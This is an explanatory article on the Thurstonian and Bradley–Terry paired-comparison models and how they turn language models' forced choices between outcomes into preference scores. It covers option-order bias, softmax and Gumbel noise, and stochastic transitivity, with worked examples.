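# Thurstonian and Bradley–Terry models of language model choices

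## How repeated choices become scores for outcomes

In a paired comparison, a judge compares two items, such as weights, essays or soft drinks, and says which has more of some attribute. Psychologists and statisticians have used the method since the 1920s, mostly for attributes that no instrument can measure. Researchers now use it to learn which outcomes a large language model prefers and whether its choices are consistent. A statistical model then turns the choices into a score for each item.

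Researchers usually turn repeated choices into scores with one of two statistical models. The Thurstonian model gives each item an average score and a variance, so some items can be noisier than others. In the Bradley–Terry model, each item has a single score and the noise is the same for all items.

### From a prompt to a count

The items in this research are outcomes, which are short texts that each describe a state of the world. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues compiled 500 of them, from "You receive a kayak" to "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation". They show a language model two outcomes, labelled Option A and Option B, ask "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and tell it to reply with one letter. This is a forced choice, since the model is given no way to answer "neither" or "I don't mind".

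One answer is weak evidence of what a language model prefers, because the model normally picks its words at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce an A on one run and a B on the next. The order in which the outcomes are listed can also affect the answer. On pairs where the language model had no clear favourite, Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, often leaned towards the letter A and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned strongly towards B. They therefore collected ten answers with the outcomes in each order and pooled all twenty.

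In an invented example, a language model chooses between a kayak (x) and a coffee mug (y). It picks the kayak in 9 of 10 answers when the kayak is Option A and in 5 of 10 when it is Option B. The pooled count is 14 of 20, a rate of 0.70. A fit to pooled counts uses only this total for the pair, so splits of 7 and 7 or 10 and 4 would give the same result. In a real and more extreme case, GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car and answered "A" in either order, which gives a pooled count of 10 of 20 for each option.

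A rate estimated from twenty answers also has a margin of error. If the answers are independent and the true rate is 0.70, the observed rate has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 0.10, so a count of 14 is compatible with true rates from roughly 0.5 to 0.9.

### Random utilities and the two formulas

If a chooser always followed a fixed ranking, every rate would be 0 or 1, so a ranking alone can't explain a rate of 0.70. In a random utility model, each outcome has a utility, a number for how attractive it is, which varies at random from one choice to the next. The chooser picks the outcome with the higher utility each time. Under this model, the kayak's utility is usually higher than the mug's, but the mug's was higher in six of the twenty answers.

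The Thurstonian model takes the draws from normal distributions (bell curves). Outcome x has mean utility μ_x and variance σ_x², outcome y has μ_y and σ_y², and the two draws are independent. Tsukida and Gupta (2011), in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data*, derive the choice rate by subtracting one draw from the other. The difference between two independent normal draws is itself normal. Its mean is μ_x − μ_y, and its variance is the sum σ_x² + σ_y². Outcome x wins whenever the difference is above zero, which happens with probability

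P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

P(x over y) is the probability of choosing x when y is the alternative, and σ_x and σ_y are the standard deviations (the square roots of the variances). Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. Φ(z) is the share of that distribution below z, so Φ(0) = 0.50 and Φ(1) = 0.84.

Suppose the kayak has a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and the mug has a mean of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The gap between the means is 0.52 and the denominator is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the probability of choosing the kayak is Φ(0.52) = 0.70, or an expected 14 choices in 20. If the mug's standard deviation triples to 2.4, the gap between the means stays the same, but the denominator grows to 2.47 and the quotient falls to 0.21. The probability drops to 0.58, or just under 12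 expected choices in 20.

The Bradley–Terry model has no variances to change:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_x − θ_y)))

θ_x and θ_y are the scores of the two outcomes, and exp is the exponential function. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 where the scores are equal. With scores of 1.05 for the kayak and 0.20 for the mug, the gap is 0.85, exp(−0.85) is 0.43, and 1/1.43 is 0.70. The calculation also runs backwards, because a count of 14 to 6 implies a gap of ln(14/6) = 0.85. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, start from an equivalent form in which each item has a positive strength π_x, equal to exp(θ_x), and x wins with probability π_x / (π_x + π_y). The odds are then simply the ratio of the strengths.

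The Bradley–Terry model is also a random utility model, although this formula includes no random draws. Tsukida and Gupta derive it by replacing the normal distribution with the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, and giving every item the same spread.

In both models, the probability of choosing one item over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 5 to every score changes no probability, so the analyst has to fix a zero point, either by making the scores sum to zero or by setting one item's score to 0, as Cattelan explains in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012). The unit is also a convention, so a 70 per cent chance of choosing one item over the other can correspond to a difference of 0.52 on the Thurstonian scale and 0.85 on the Bradley–Terry scale.

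### Origins, and Thurstone's Cases III and V

Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, published his model in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* in 1927. He began from the fact that a person who compares the same two handwriting specimens on several occasions does not always give the same verdict. He concluded that the impression a specimen makes must fluctuate, and he called the standard deviation of these fluctuations the specimen's discriminal dispersion, which is the σ in the formula above. The Bradley–Terry model dates back to Zermelo (1929), whose *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* used the ratio of strengths to rate chess players in tournaments where some pairs met more often than others. Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, which dates Zermelo's paper a year earlier, describes the field as mostly dormant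 for about the next 25 years. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same formula independently in 1952. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) traces his interest to tests of taste and smell and credits Zermelo with having the model first.

Thurstone's full law also includes the correlation ρ between the two impressions in a single comparison, which makes the variance of their difference σ_x² + σ_y² − 2ρσ_xσ_y. He set out five cases that simplify the law to different degrees, and Cases III and V are the ones that matter for language models.

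Case III, the Thurstonian model defined above, sets the correlation ρ to zero and lets each item have its own dispersion. Thurstone knew that zero correlation was an idealisation. A judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens, which makes the correlation positive, while a contrast between the specimens pushes the two impressions apart and makes it negative. Thurstone hoped these effects would be slight for complex items such as handwriting.

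Case V adds the assumption that all dispersions are equal, which gives the equal-variance Thurstonian model. The denominator is then the same for every pair. Thurstone thought this adequate for "rather coarse scaling" but warned that the assumption "should not be made without experimental test". If the dispersions differ, assuming they are equal can distort the scores. *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, another of Thurstone's 1927 papers, gives an example with three specimens, A, B and C. B's dispersion is 1.5 times A's, and C's is 1.5 times B's. Judges prefer B to A 71 per cent of the time and C to B equally often. Under Case V, these equal rates would imply equal steps, but in the example the step from B to C is 1.5 times the step from A to B.

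The term "Thurstonian model" can refer to different models. Mattos and Ramos (2021), in *Bayesian Paired Comparison with the bpcs package*, point out that Case V became the popular version because it is easy to compute, and that many writers call it simply the Thurstonian model. Mazeika and colleagues use the same name for Case III.

### Two choices inside one comparison

Comparing how well the Thurstonian and Bradley–Terry models predict the same counts doesn't show why one does better, because the models differ in both the curve and the noise. The curve, which converts a gap between scores into a probability, can be normal or logistic. The noise can be common to all outcomes or separate for each. Either curve can be combined with either treatment of the noise, so there are four possible models.

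| | One noise level for all outcomes | A separate noise level for each outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Normal curve | Equal-variance Thurstonian model (Case V): Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / (σ√2) ) | Thurstonian model (Case III): Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) ) |
| Logistic curve | Bradley–Terry model: 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_x − θ_y))) | Unequal-noise logistic model: 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_x − θ_y) / √(s_x² + s_y²))) |

The formula in the bottom right cell is one of several possible ways to give a logistic curve unequal noise, with s_x and s_y as the noise levels of the two outcomes. This model has no settled name and is included to complete the table. The usual comparison between "Thurstone" and "Bradley–Terry" is between the top right and bottom left cells. Both the curve and the noise assumption differ between those cells, so a difference in fit could come from either change. Isolating the effect of separate variances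 requires comparing the two models within a row.

In *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* (1932), Thurstone himself compared Case V with Case III, using forms from 250 pupils at a Chicago high school. For each of 78 pairs drawn from thirteen nationalities and races, the pupils underlined the group they would rather associate with. The predicted proportions missed the observed ones by 0.0355 on average under Case V and by 0.0249 under Case III. Both cases use the normal curve, so its shape cannot explain the improvement. Some of the improvement may be due to overfitting, because Case III had an extra dispersion to adjust for nearly every group and Thurstone measured the errors on the same answers from which he had calculated the scores.

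### Close scores, large variances, large standard errors

People call a preference "uncertain" for different reasons, and the models keep these apart.

A language model may split its choices evenly between two outcomes because their scores are close. For example, if x and y both have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the model will choose each half the time. It can still firmly prefer x to a third outcome. If z has a mean of 0 and the same standard deviation, the model will choose x over z 98 per cent of the time.

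An outcome with a large variance keeps that variance in every comparison. Suppose w has the same mean as x, 1.5, but a standard deviation of 2. It ties with x, just as y does, so that comparison doesn't reveal the extra noise. The noise does affect the comparison with z, which w wins only 77 per cent of the time.

A large standard error on a score reflects a shortage of data. Cattelan fits the equal-variance Thurstonian model to the choices of 303 Vienna students among six universities for a semester abroad. With Stockholm fixed at 0, London scores 0.982 with a standard error of 0.045, and Paris scores 0.561 with a standard error of 0.044. The model predicts that a student prefers London to Paris with probability Φ(0.982 − 0.561) = 0.66. In the data, 186 students chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference, so London's share is also 0.66 if the undecided are split evenly. This fit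 doesn't give each university its own variance, but the scores still have standard errors, which would roughly halve with four times as many students. More answers would make the estimate of a Thurstonian variance more precise, but would not tend to make the variance smaller. That estimate has its own standard error, and Thurstone described the probable errors of his 1932 dispersions as "undoubtedly large".

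### What the variance stands for

In 1927 Thurstone was modelling a single observer, and an ambiguous specimen had a large dispersion because it struck the same person differently on different occasions. In 1932 the pupils judged each pair only once, so the calculation could not separate differences between pupils from variation within each pupil. Thurstone used the same formula but now interpreted dispersion as disagreement within a population. The largest dispersion was for Jews, which he took to mean that attitudes towards Jews varied more from pupil to pupil than attitudes towards any other group.

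Pooling judges' choices can hide disagreement between them, as in an example Bradley retells from his 1952 paper with Terry. Two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, five times for each pair of diets. The first judge chose the pork from diet 1 in only 1 of 10 comparisons, and the second chose it in 7 of 10. The pooled count, 8 of 20, looks like near indifference. A test on the pooled data gives no evidence that the diets differ (a chi-square of 1.07 on 2 degrees of freedom). But a test for disagreement between the judges gives a chi-square of 8.50, also on 2 degrees of freedom, and a value that large would occur by chance less than 2 per cent of the time.

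Counts of a language model's choices similarly pool answers across wordings and option orders instead of judges. If a Thurstonian model fitted to these counts gives an outcome a large variance, that variance could reflect the language model answering the same prompt differently from run to run, or answering each version of the prompt consistently but choosing differently across versions.

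## Normal or logistic curve: why this difference is small

When every outcome has the same noise, the Thurstonian and Bradley–Terry models differ only in that one uses a normal curve and the other a logistic curve. These curves have almost the same shape. When scaled to match, they differ by at most about one percentage point, so it can take thousands of answers to show which model fits better. If a Thurstonian model with separate variances fits a language model's choices clearly better than Bradley–Terry does, the curve is unlikely to be the main reason.

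### Where the two curves come from

Let d be the score of x minus the score of y. The equal-variance Thurstonian formula is Φ(d / (σ√2)), where σ√2 is the standard deviation of the difference between the two normal draws. If we measure d in units of this standard deviation, the formula becomes Φ(d), which statisticians call the probit form.

The logistic form comes from Gumbel noise. A standard Gumbel draw falls below t with probability exp(−e^(−t)), and very high draws are more common than very low ones. Suppose that outcome x has utility θ_x plus a Gumbel draw, and write π_x for its strength, exp(θ_x). The chance that y's utility falls below t is exp(−π_y e^(−t)), and the density of x's utility at t is π_x e^(−t) exp(−π_x e^(−t)). For x to win, its utility must take some value t while y's falls below t, so the probability is the product of these two expressions, integrated over all t. Hamilton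 and colleagues work through the integral. Substituting s for e^(−t) makes it short:

P(x over y) = ∫₀^∞ π_x exp(−(π_x + π_y)s) ds = π_x / (π_x + π_y)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula. Each Gumbel distribution is lopsided, but the difference between independent draws from two Gumbel distributions with the same spread follows a symmetric logistic distribution. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (Vojnović and Yun, 2017) gives the variance of a standard Gumbel draw as π²/6, where π is now the number 3.14. The difference between two independent standard draws therefore has a variance of π²/3, or 3.29, and a standard deviation of 1.81.

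In 1967, Thompson and Singh gave a psychological reason for each kind of noise, as Hamilton and colleagues recount. They supposed that a sensation results from many small, independent stimuli. If the sensation is the average of the stimuli, its distribution approaches the normal. If it is the largest stimulus, its distribution approaches the Gumbel for many common kinds of stimulus.

Stern (1990), in *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models*, connected the two curves through a contest in which two players score points at random and the first to reach r points wins. When r is 1, the first point decides the contest and the Bradley–Terry formula holds exactly. As r grows, the distribution of the time a player needs to reach r points becomes closer to normal, and the formula approaches the equal-variance Thurstonian model. Values of r in between give intermediate curves.

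### Matching the units

Without rescaling, the logistic curve is flatter than the normal curve because its noise has a standard deviation of 1.81 rather than 1. Multiplying the gap by 1.702 before applying the logistic function brings the two curves within 0.0095 of each other everywhere, a difference of at most about 0.2 expected choices in every twenty answers.

| Gap d, in standard deviations of the normal difference | Normal: Φ(d) | Logistic: 1 / (1 + exp(−1.702d)) |
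|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6915 | 0.7008 |
| 1 | 0.8413 | 0.8458 |
| 2 | 0.9772 | 0.9678 |
| 3 | 0.9987 | 0.9940 |
| 4 | 0.99997 | 0.9989 |

No single factor matches the curves exactly. A factor of 1.60 gives them equal slopes at zero, and 1.81 gives them equal standard deviations. For the kayak and the mug, with a choice rate of 0.70, the logistic gap was 0.85 and the normal gap was 0.52, a ratio of 1.62. The ratios are similar in fitted models. In an example from *On the Predictive Properties of Binary Link Functions* (2015) that predicts the sex of crabs from their body measurements, one coefficient is −3.56 with the normal curve and −6.18 with the logistic, a ratio of 1.74. The other coefficients have nearly the same ratio.

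Data on a single pair cannot show which curve fits better, because both can match any rate exactly. The curves make different predictions only when scores fitted to some pairs are used to predict the rate for another. Suppose a language model picks a kayak over a mug 70 per cent of the time, and the mug over a pen 70 per cent of the time. Under the normal curve, the two score gaps of 0.524 add up to 1.049, so the model should pick the kayak over the pen 85.3 per cent of the time. Under the logistic curve, the two odds of 7 to 3 multiply to 49 to 9, which gives 84.5 per cent. Even if we knew the first two rates exactly, we would need about 8,000 answers on the kayak and the pen before this difference was twice the standard error.

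### Lopsided pairs

The curves differ most, in relative terms, where one outcome nearly always wins. At a gap of three standard deviations, the weaker outcome wins with probability 0.0013 under the normal curve and 0.0060 under the matched logistic. In 20 samples, the stronger outcome wins all 20 with a probability of 97 per cent under the normal curve and 89 per cent under the logistic.

In a study with a hundred pairs like this, we would expect about 3 upsets under the normal curve and 12 under the logistic curve, a large enough difference to notice. This comparison only works if other pairs fix the size of the gap. Otherwise, the logistic fit can widen the gap from 3 to about 3.9 and predict the same few upsets as the normal curve.

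*A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (2023) criticises the normal curve because its light tails make the probability of choosing the worse option drop too quickly when the options are far apart. This matters when a language model occasionally gives a stray answer. When the options are four standard deviations apart, the probability of choosing the worse one is about 1 in 32,000 under the normal curve and 1 in 900 under the logistic. One stray "B" therefore pulls the two scores together more strongly in a normal fit, unless the analyst adds a coin-flip term to the choice rule.

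### Attempts to tell the curves apart

*Choosing Between the Logit and Probit Models* (Giles, 2016) describes how Chambers and Cox (1967) tested whether data came from a logistic or a normal curve. They took the logistic curve as the null hypothesis and looked for the test most likely to reject it when the true curve was normal, then swapped the two curves. In simulations, the tests needed fairly large samples to have much chance of telling the curves apart.

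Giles also reports a 2010 study by Chen and Tsurumi, who tried five criteria for choosing between the two models. None worked well when the data split about evenly between the two answers. With uneven splits, only two worked, and they needed at least 1,000 observations. This fits the table above, since the curves differ mainly at extreme rates.

In simulations with 100 observations, *New goodness-of-fit diagnostics for conditional discrete response models* (2017) found the normal and logistic curves "almost impossible to distinguish". The same tests readily detected when a model wrongly ignored the effect of earlier observations on later ones, so weak tests alone don't explain the difficulty.

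Stern (1992) addressed this question for paired comparisons in *Are all linear paired comparison models empirically equivalent?* In a linear model, the choice probability depends only on the difference between two scores. Hamilton and colleagues cite Stern, along with Chambers and Cox, for the finding that the fitted models are usually very similar. Vojnović and Yun cite Stern for what they call the folklore that such models predict about equally well. Their own results show that the noise distribution can strongly affect how precisely the scores can be estimated. But the contrast they stress appears as the chooser picks from larger sets, whereas a forced choice has only two options.

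Real data sometimes fit one curve better than the other. *Determinants of financial and digital inclusion in West and Central Africa* (2025) applies the Vuong test, which compares the fit of two models, to survey answers about accounts, saving and borrowing. The logistic curve fitted better for most questions, in one case with a test statistic of −4.9, well past the −1.96 needed for significance. The normal curve fitted better for one question in each of three samples, a different question each time. These results give little reason to expect one curve to be right in general. A curve can also fit better because it compensates for something the regression leaves out.

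### Why softmax seems to favour the logistic curve

Language models offer a more specific reason to use the logistic curve. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum. When we compare the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B", the sum cancels. If the logits are u_A and u_B, then

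P(A) / P(B) = exp(u_A − u_B)

At a sampling temperature of 1, the odds between the two labels are exactly the exponential of their logit gap, even when the language model gives some probability to other tokens. In an experiment in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the two labels.

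Buchanan and Foster use softmax to build a random utility model. They show that sampling a token is equivalent to adding an independent Gumbel draw to each logit and picking the token with the highest total. An economist studying people has to assume a noise distribution and infer the utilities from choices, but a researcher studying an open-weight model can read the logits directly, and the Gumbel noise follows from the sampling rule.

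But this result concerns the tokens "A" and "B" in a single prompt, where the logistic form rules nothing out. Any probability strictly between 0 and 1 is the logistic function of some gap, and Φ of some other gap. The Bradley–Terry model also requires the gaps to add up across outcomes, which is a much stronger assumption. If the log odds (the logarithm of the odds) are 0.85 for the kayak over the mug and 0.85 for the mug over the pen, they must be 1.70 for the kayak over the pen. Hamilton and colleagues recount how Good derived the whole model from this one requirement in 1955.

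Softmax doesn't impose the requirement, because the kayak and the pen appear in a new prompt, for which the language model computes new logits. A gap of 0.5 or 3 would be as compatible with softmax as 1.70. Mazeika and colleagues' 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and Bradley–Terry must fit them all with 499 free scores. Buchanan and Foster likewise call their conditions for stable preferences "not mechanical consequences of the architecture" and test them separately.

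Their experiment asked twelve language models to choose between financial portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation. For the seven open-weight models, they regressed the logit gaps on the differences in return and risk. The regression gives each portfolio a single score, so its predicted gaps must add up. It accounted for between 89 and 98 per cent of the variation in the gaps, which is good evidence that additivity can hold approximately. The remaining variation can't be sampling noise, because the prompt fully determines these logits. Outcomes as different as a kayak and an asteroid impact may be harder to place on one scale than portfolios described by two numbers.

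Another test shows how much a logit gap can depend on the rest of the prompt. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio with a lower return and higher risk than either of the others. If each portfolio had a fixed score, this would leave the odds between the original two unchanged, and an index would equal 1. The index averaged 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.12 for Google's Gemma 4. In a single comparison, 0.92 would mean that the odds changed by a factor of about 1.2, and 0.12 would mean a factor of about 15. This isn't a direct test of Bradley–Terry, which only describes pairs.

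Pooling answers from the two option orders can also make choice rates depart from Bradley–Terry, even when the underlying gaps add up perfectly. If a language model favours the letter A, its logit gap shifts towards whichever outcome has that label. With a shift of 3, underlying gaps of 1 and 2 become pooled log odds of 0.20 and 0.54, so doubling the underlying gap more than doubles the pooled one. Buchanan and Foster remove a constant shift by averaging the log odds from the two orders. In the earlier example, the language model chose the kayak in 9 of 10 answers in one order and 5 of 10 in the other. The log odds are 2.20 and 0, so their average is 1.10, which corresponds to a rate of 0.75, compared with a pooled rate of 0.70.

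### A logistic model with varying noise

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a heteroskedastic Bradley–Terry model, which keeps the logistic curve but lets the noise level vary. Their subject is training language models on people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. Some prompts are unclear, and people's judgements of the responses may then be less consistent. For a prompt y, the model multiplies both Gumbel draws by a noise scale q(y), which gives

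P(response 1 over response 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂) / q(y)))

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards, or scores, of the two responses. A reward gap of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 when q is 1 and 0.73 when q is 2. Doubling the gap to 4 as well brings the probability back to 0.88, so choices alone reveal only the ratio of the gap to the noise scale. Khorasani and colleagues use ratings of how strongly people prefer a response to help fit the scale. They don't claim that the fitted scale equals the true noise in people's judgements, and they show that variation in the length of responses can by itself produce different fitted scales for different prompts.

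This model sets one noise level for each prompt, which both responses share, whereas a Thurstonian model gives each outcome its own variance. The closest equivalent would be to give each outcome its own Gumbel scale, but the difference between two Gumbel draws with unequal scales is neither logistic nor symmetric. If the mug had no noise and the kayak had the same mean utility with Gumbel noise, the kayak would win only 43 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if its noise were normal.

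## What a separate variance for each outcome allows

With 500 outcomes, the Thurstonian model has 499 free scores, as Bradley–Terry does, plus 499 free variances, since one of the 500 variances only sets the unit. The extra parameters let it fit data in which every comparison involving a particular outcome is erratic. But no set of variances can produce a cycle in which x usually beats y, y usually beats z and z usually beats x.

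### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

A person who prefers x to y and y to z should also prefer x to z. When choices vary from one occasion to the next, this requirement has three common versions. All three apply when the person chooses x over y at least half the time and y over z at least half the time.

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires x to beat z at least half the time.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires x to beat z at least as often as the smaller of the two other rates.
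- Strong stochastic transitivity requires x to beat z at least as often as the larger of the two.

If the first two rates are 0.6 and 0.8, the minimum rate for x over z is therefore 0.5, 0.6 or 0.8. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2024) uses a slightly stricter moderate version, in which the rate for x over z must exceed the smaller of the first two unless all three rates are equal. No finite sample could distinguish the two moderate versions.

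With equal noise, strong transitivity always holds. The rate at which x is chosen over y is F(score of x − score of y), where F is a rising curve that equals 0.5 at zero. If x beats y and y beats z, each at least half the time, neither score gap is negative. The gap from x to z is the sum of those two gaps, so it is at least as large as either one. Because F rises, x then beats z at least as often as x beats y or y beats z. This argument works for any such curve, and *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists strong transitivity as a property of all models based on score differences.

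An equal-noise model can't fit data that break strong transitivity, whichever curve it uses. He and Natenzon cite a 1969 result by Tversky and Russo that applies even when the choice rate isn't a function of the difference in scores. If each outcome has one score, and the rate of choosing x over y rises with the score of x and falls with the score of y by the same rule for every pair, strong transitivity must hold.

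*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) lists "the Thurstone model" and Bradley–Terry as special cases of the strongly transitive models, but this is true of the Thurstone model only when all outcomes have the same variance.

### An example with one noisy outcome

Suppose A has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, B has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and C has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The Thurstonian formula gives

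P(A over B) = Φ(0.5 / √(0.09 + 0.09)) = Φ(1.179) = 0.881

P(B over C) = Φ(0.5 / √(0.09 + 4)) = Φ(0.247) = 0.598

P(A over C) = Φ(1.0 / √(0.09 + 4)) = Φ(0.494) = 0.690

Strong transitivity requires A to beat C at least 88.1 per cent of the time, but A beats C only 69.0 per cent of the time. The gap between the means of A and C is twice the gap between those of A and B, but the standard deviation of the noise is almost five times as large as when A is compared with B.

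Suppose a researcher knows these three rates exactly and fits the two equal-noise models to them by maximum likelihood, weighting each pair equally.

| Pair | Actual rate | Bradley–Terry fit | Equal-variance Thurstonian fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.881 | 0.785 | 0.787 |
| B over C | 0.598 | 0.502 | 0.496 |
| A over C | 0.690 | 0.786 | 0.784 |

Both fits miss every rate by about ten percentage points. More data would not help, because the fits already use the exact rates. Both fits place B and C almost level, although B's mean is exactly halfway between the means of A and C, and the equal-variance Thurstonian fit places C slightly above B. The two fits use different curves but have the same kind of error, so the cause is their shared assumption of equal noise.

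C's noise alone has moved B to the bottom of the Bradley–Terry scores. If C's standard deviation were 0.3 like the others, A would beat C 99.1 per cent of the time, B would beat C 88.1 per cent of the time, and Bradley–Terry would put B halfway between A and C.

Bradley–Terry estimates strengths from the items' total wins. Hamilton and colleagues recount a 1963 result by Bühlmann and Huber, who derived the model from the single requirement that each item's total number of wins carry all the information about its strength. The maximum-likelihood fit makes the predicted totals equal the observed ones. If the language model compares each pair once, B's expected number of wins is 0.119 against A and 0.598 against C, a total of 0.717. C's is 0.310 against A and 0.402 against B, a total of 0.713. The totals are nearly equal, so the scores are too. C's wins against A come mostly from its own noise,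 but the fit cannot discount them.

The scores also depend on which pairs the researcher asks about. If the data include only A against B and A against C, Bradley–Terry fits both rates perfectly, but it scores C well above B and predicts that C would beat B 77 per cent of the time. In fact, B beats C 60 per cent of the time. If the data include only A against B and B against C, the fit puts B above C. When a model's assumptions hold, the choice of pairs affects how precise the scores are, but here it reverses the ranking of B and C.

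### When unequal variances break strong transitivity

Choices can satisfy strong transitivity even when the outcomes' variances differ a good deal. If A and B keep their values and C's standard deviation grows from 0.3, the probability of choosing A over C stays above that of choosing A over B until C's standard deviation reaches 0.79, more than two and a half times that of the others.

A violation also requires an outcome at one end of the ranking to be noisier than the one in the middle. Suppose that x ranks above y and y above z. The rate for x over z can fall below the rate for x over y only if the comparison with z is noisier, which means that z has a larger variance than y. Similarly, the rate for x over z can fall below the rate for y over z only if x has a larger variance than y. In the example, if the Thurstonian model is correct, we can infer from the three rates alone that C is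 noisier than B.

If the noisy outcome is in the middle, strong transitivity holds but Bradley–Terry can still fit badly. If B instead has the standard deviation of 2 and C has 0.3, A beats B 59.8 per cent of the time, B beats C 59.8 per cent, and A beats C 99.1 per cent. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives 72.0, 72.0 and 86.9 per cent. The model can only bring the third rate that high by overstating the first two. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) make the same point more generally in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, with examples of strongly transitive choice rates that both standard models fit poorly. A check for strong transitivity can therefore rule out equal noise but can't confirm it.

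### Violations in people and frogs

He and Natenzon quote a 1992 review by Mellers and colleagues, who found that real choices frequently violate strong transitivity but often satisfy the weak and moderate versions, with a few exceptions.

In an experiment by Tversky and Russo, prison inmates in Michigan were asked to pick the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others of equal area. Inmates chose it 85 per cent of the time against the rectangle with a similar shape and 67 per cent of the time against the one with a different shape. They split evenly between the two equal rectangles, so strong transitivity would have required at least 85 per cent in both comparisons. In another experiment, female túngara frogs chose between recorded mating calls. They preferred call B to call A in 63 per cent of trials, A to C in 84 per cent, and B to C in only 69 per cent.

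The Thurstonian model can match both sets of rates. For the frogs, it needs a larger variance for call B than for call A. It can also match a more demanding set of choices that 21 Caltech students made between lotteries. The experimenters adjusted a high-risk and a low-risk lottery until each student was roughly indifferent between them, then added a better lottery and a worse one. Students chose the better lottery over the low-risk one 95 per cent of the time, but over the high-risk one only 78 per cent of the time. They chose the low-risk lottery over the worse one 96 per cent of the time, but the high-risk lottery over the worse one only 67 per cent of the time. The model can fit both violations if the high-risk lottery has a much larger variance than the low-risk one.

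But a good fit doesn't show that any chooser was noisy, because pooling people with different tastes can produce the same rates. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives an example from a snack experiment in which participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84 per cent of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58 per cent of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61 per cent of the time. If KitKat and M&M's have the same standard deviation, the Thurstonian model can match these rates only by giving Fruit Snacks a standard deviation roughly 18 times as large.

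Si shows that four groups of people who never waver would produce the same figures:

| Share of people | Fixed ranking |
|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks |
| 23% | Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's |

Most people in this population put Fruit Snacks either first or last. The pooled rates make the snack look erratic, although each person's opinion is fixed. Si tested this explanation on the snack data and on judgements of image similarity. In both cases, differences between people were enough to explain the failures of strong transitivity.

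### What the Thurstonian model still forbids

Majority cycles are impossible in the Thurstonian model, whatever the variances. The rate at which x is chosen over y is Φ of the difference between their means (x's minus y's) divided by a positive number, and Φ is at least 0.5 exactly when its argument is at least zero. So x beats y at least half the time if and only if x's mean is at least as high as y's. A large variance can bring the rate arbitrarily close to 0.5 but can't move it to the other side. Because the ordering of the means is transitive, the choice rates satisfy weak transitivity, and cycles of any length are ruled out.

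The proof of moderate transitivity uses the denominator of the formula. Write s_xy for √(σ_x² + σ_y²), the standard deviation of the difference between the two draws. These quantities obey the triangle inequality, so going directly from x to z is never longer than going through y:

s_xz = √(σ_x² + σ_z²) ≤ σ_x + σ_z ≤ s_xy + s_yz

The first step holds because squaring σ_x + σ_z gives σ_x² + σ_z² plus a term that can't be negative. The second holds because σ_x is at most s_xy and σ_z is at most s_yz.

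Now suppose x beats y and y beats z at least half the time. Let a = (μ_x − μ_y) / s_xy and b = (μ_y − μ_z) / s_yz, so that the two choice rates are Φ(a) and Φ(b), and let m be the smaller of a and b. Then

μ_x − μ_z = a·s_xy + b·s_yz ≥ m(s_xy + s_yz) ≥ m·s_xz

Dividing by s_xz shows that the rate of choosing x over z is at least Φ(m), the smaller of the other two rates. In the example with A, B and C, the smaller rate was 0.598 and the rate of choosing A over C was 0.690, as moderate transitivity requires.

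He and Natenzon credit this argument to Halff (1976), who applied it to a broader class called moderate utility models. In these models, the choice rate rises with the utility gap divided by a distance between the two options, where the distance can be any measure that obeys the triangle inequality. He and Natenzon's main result is the converse, that a moderate utility model can represent any moderately transitive set of choice rates. They also count how many rankings of the choice rates each form of transitivity allows. If three options have a known majority order and their three pairwise choice rates all differ, those rates can be ranked in six ways. Weak transitivity allows all six, moderate transitivity four and strong transitivity two. With five options, moderate transitivity allows fewer than one in seventeen of the rankings that weak transitivity allows.

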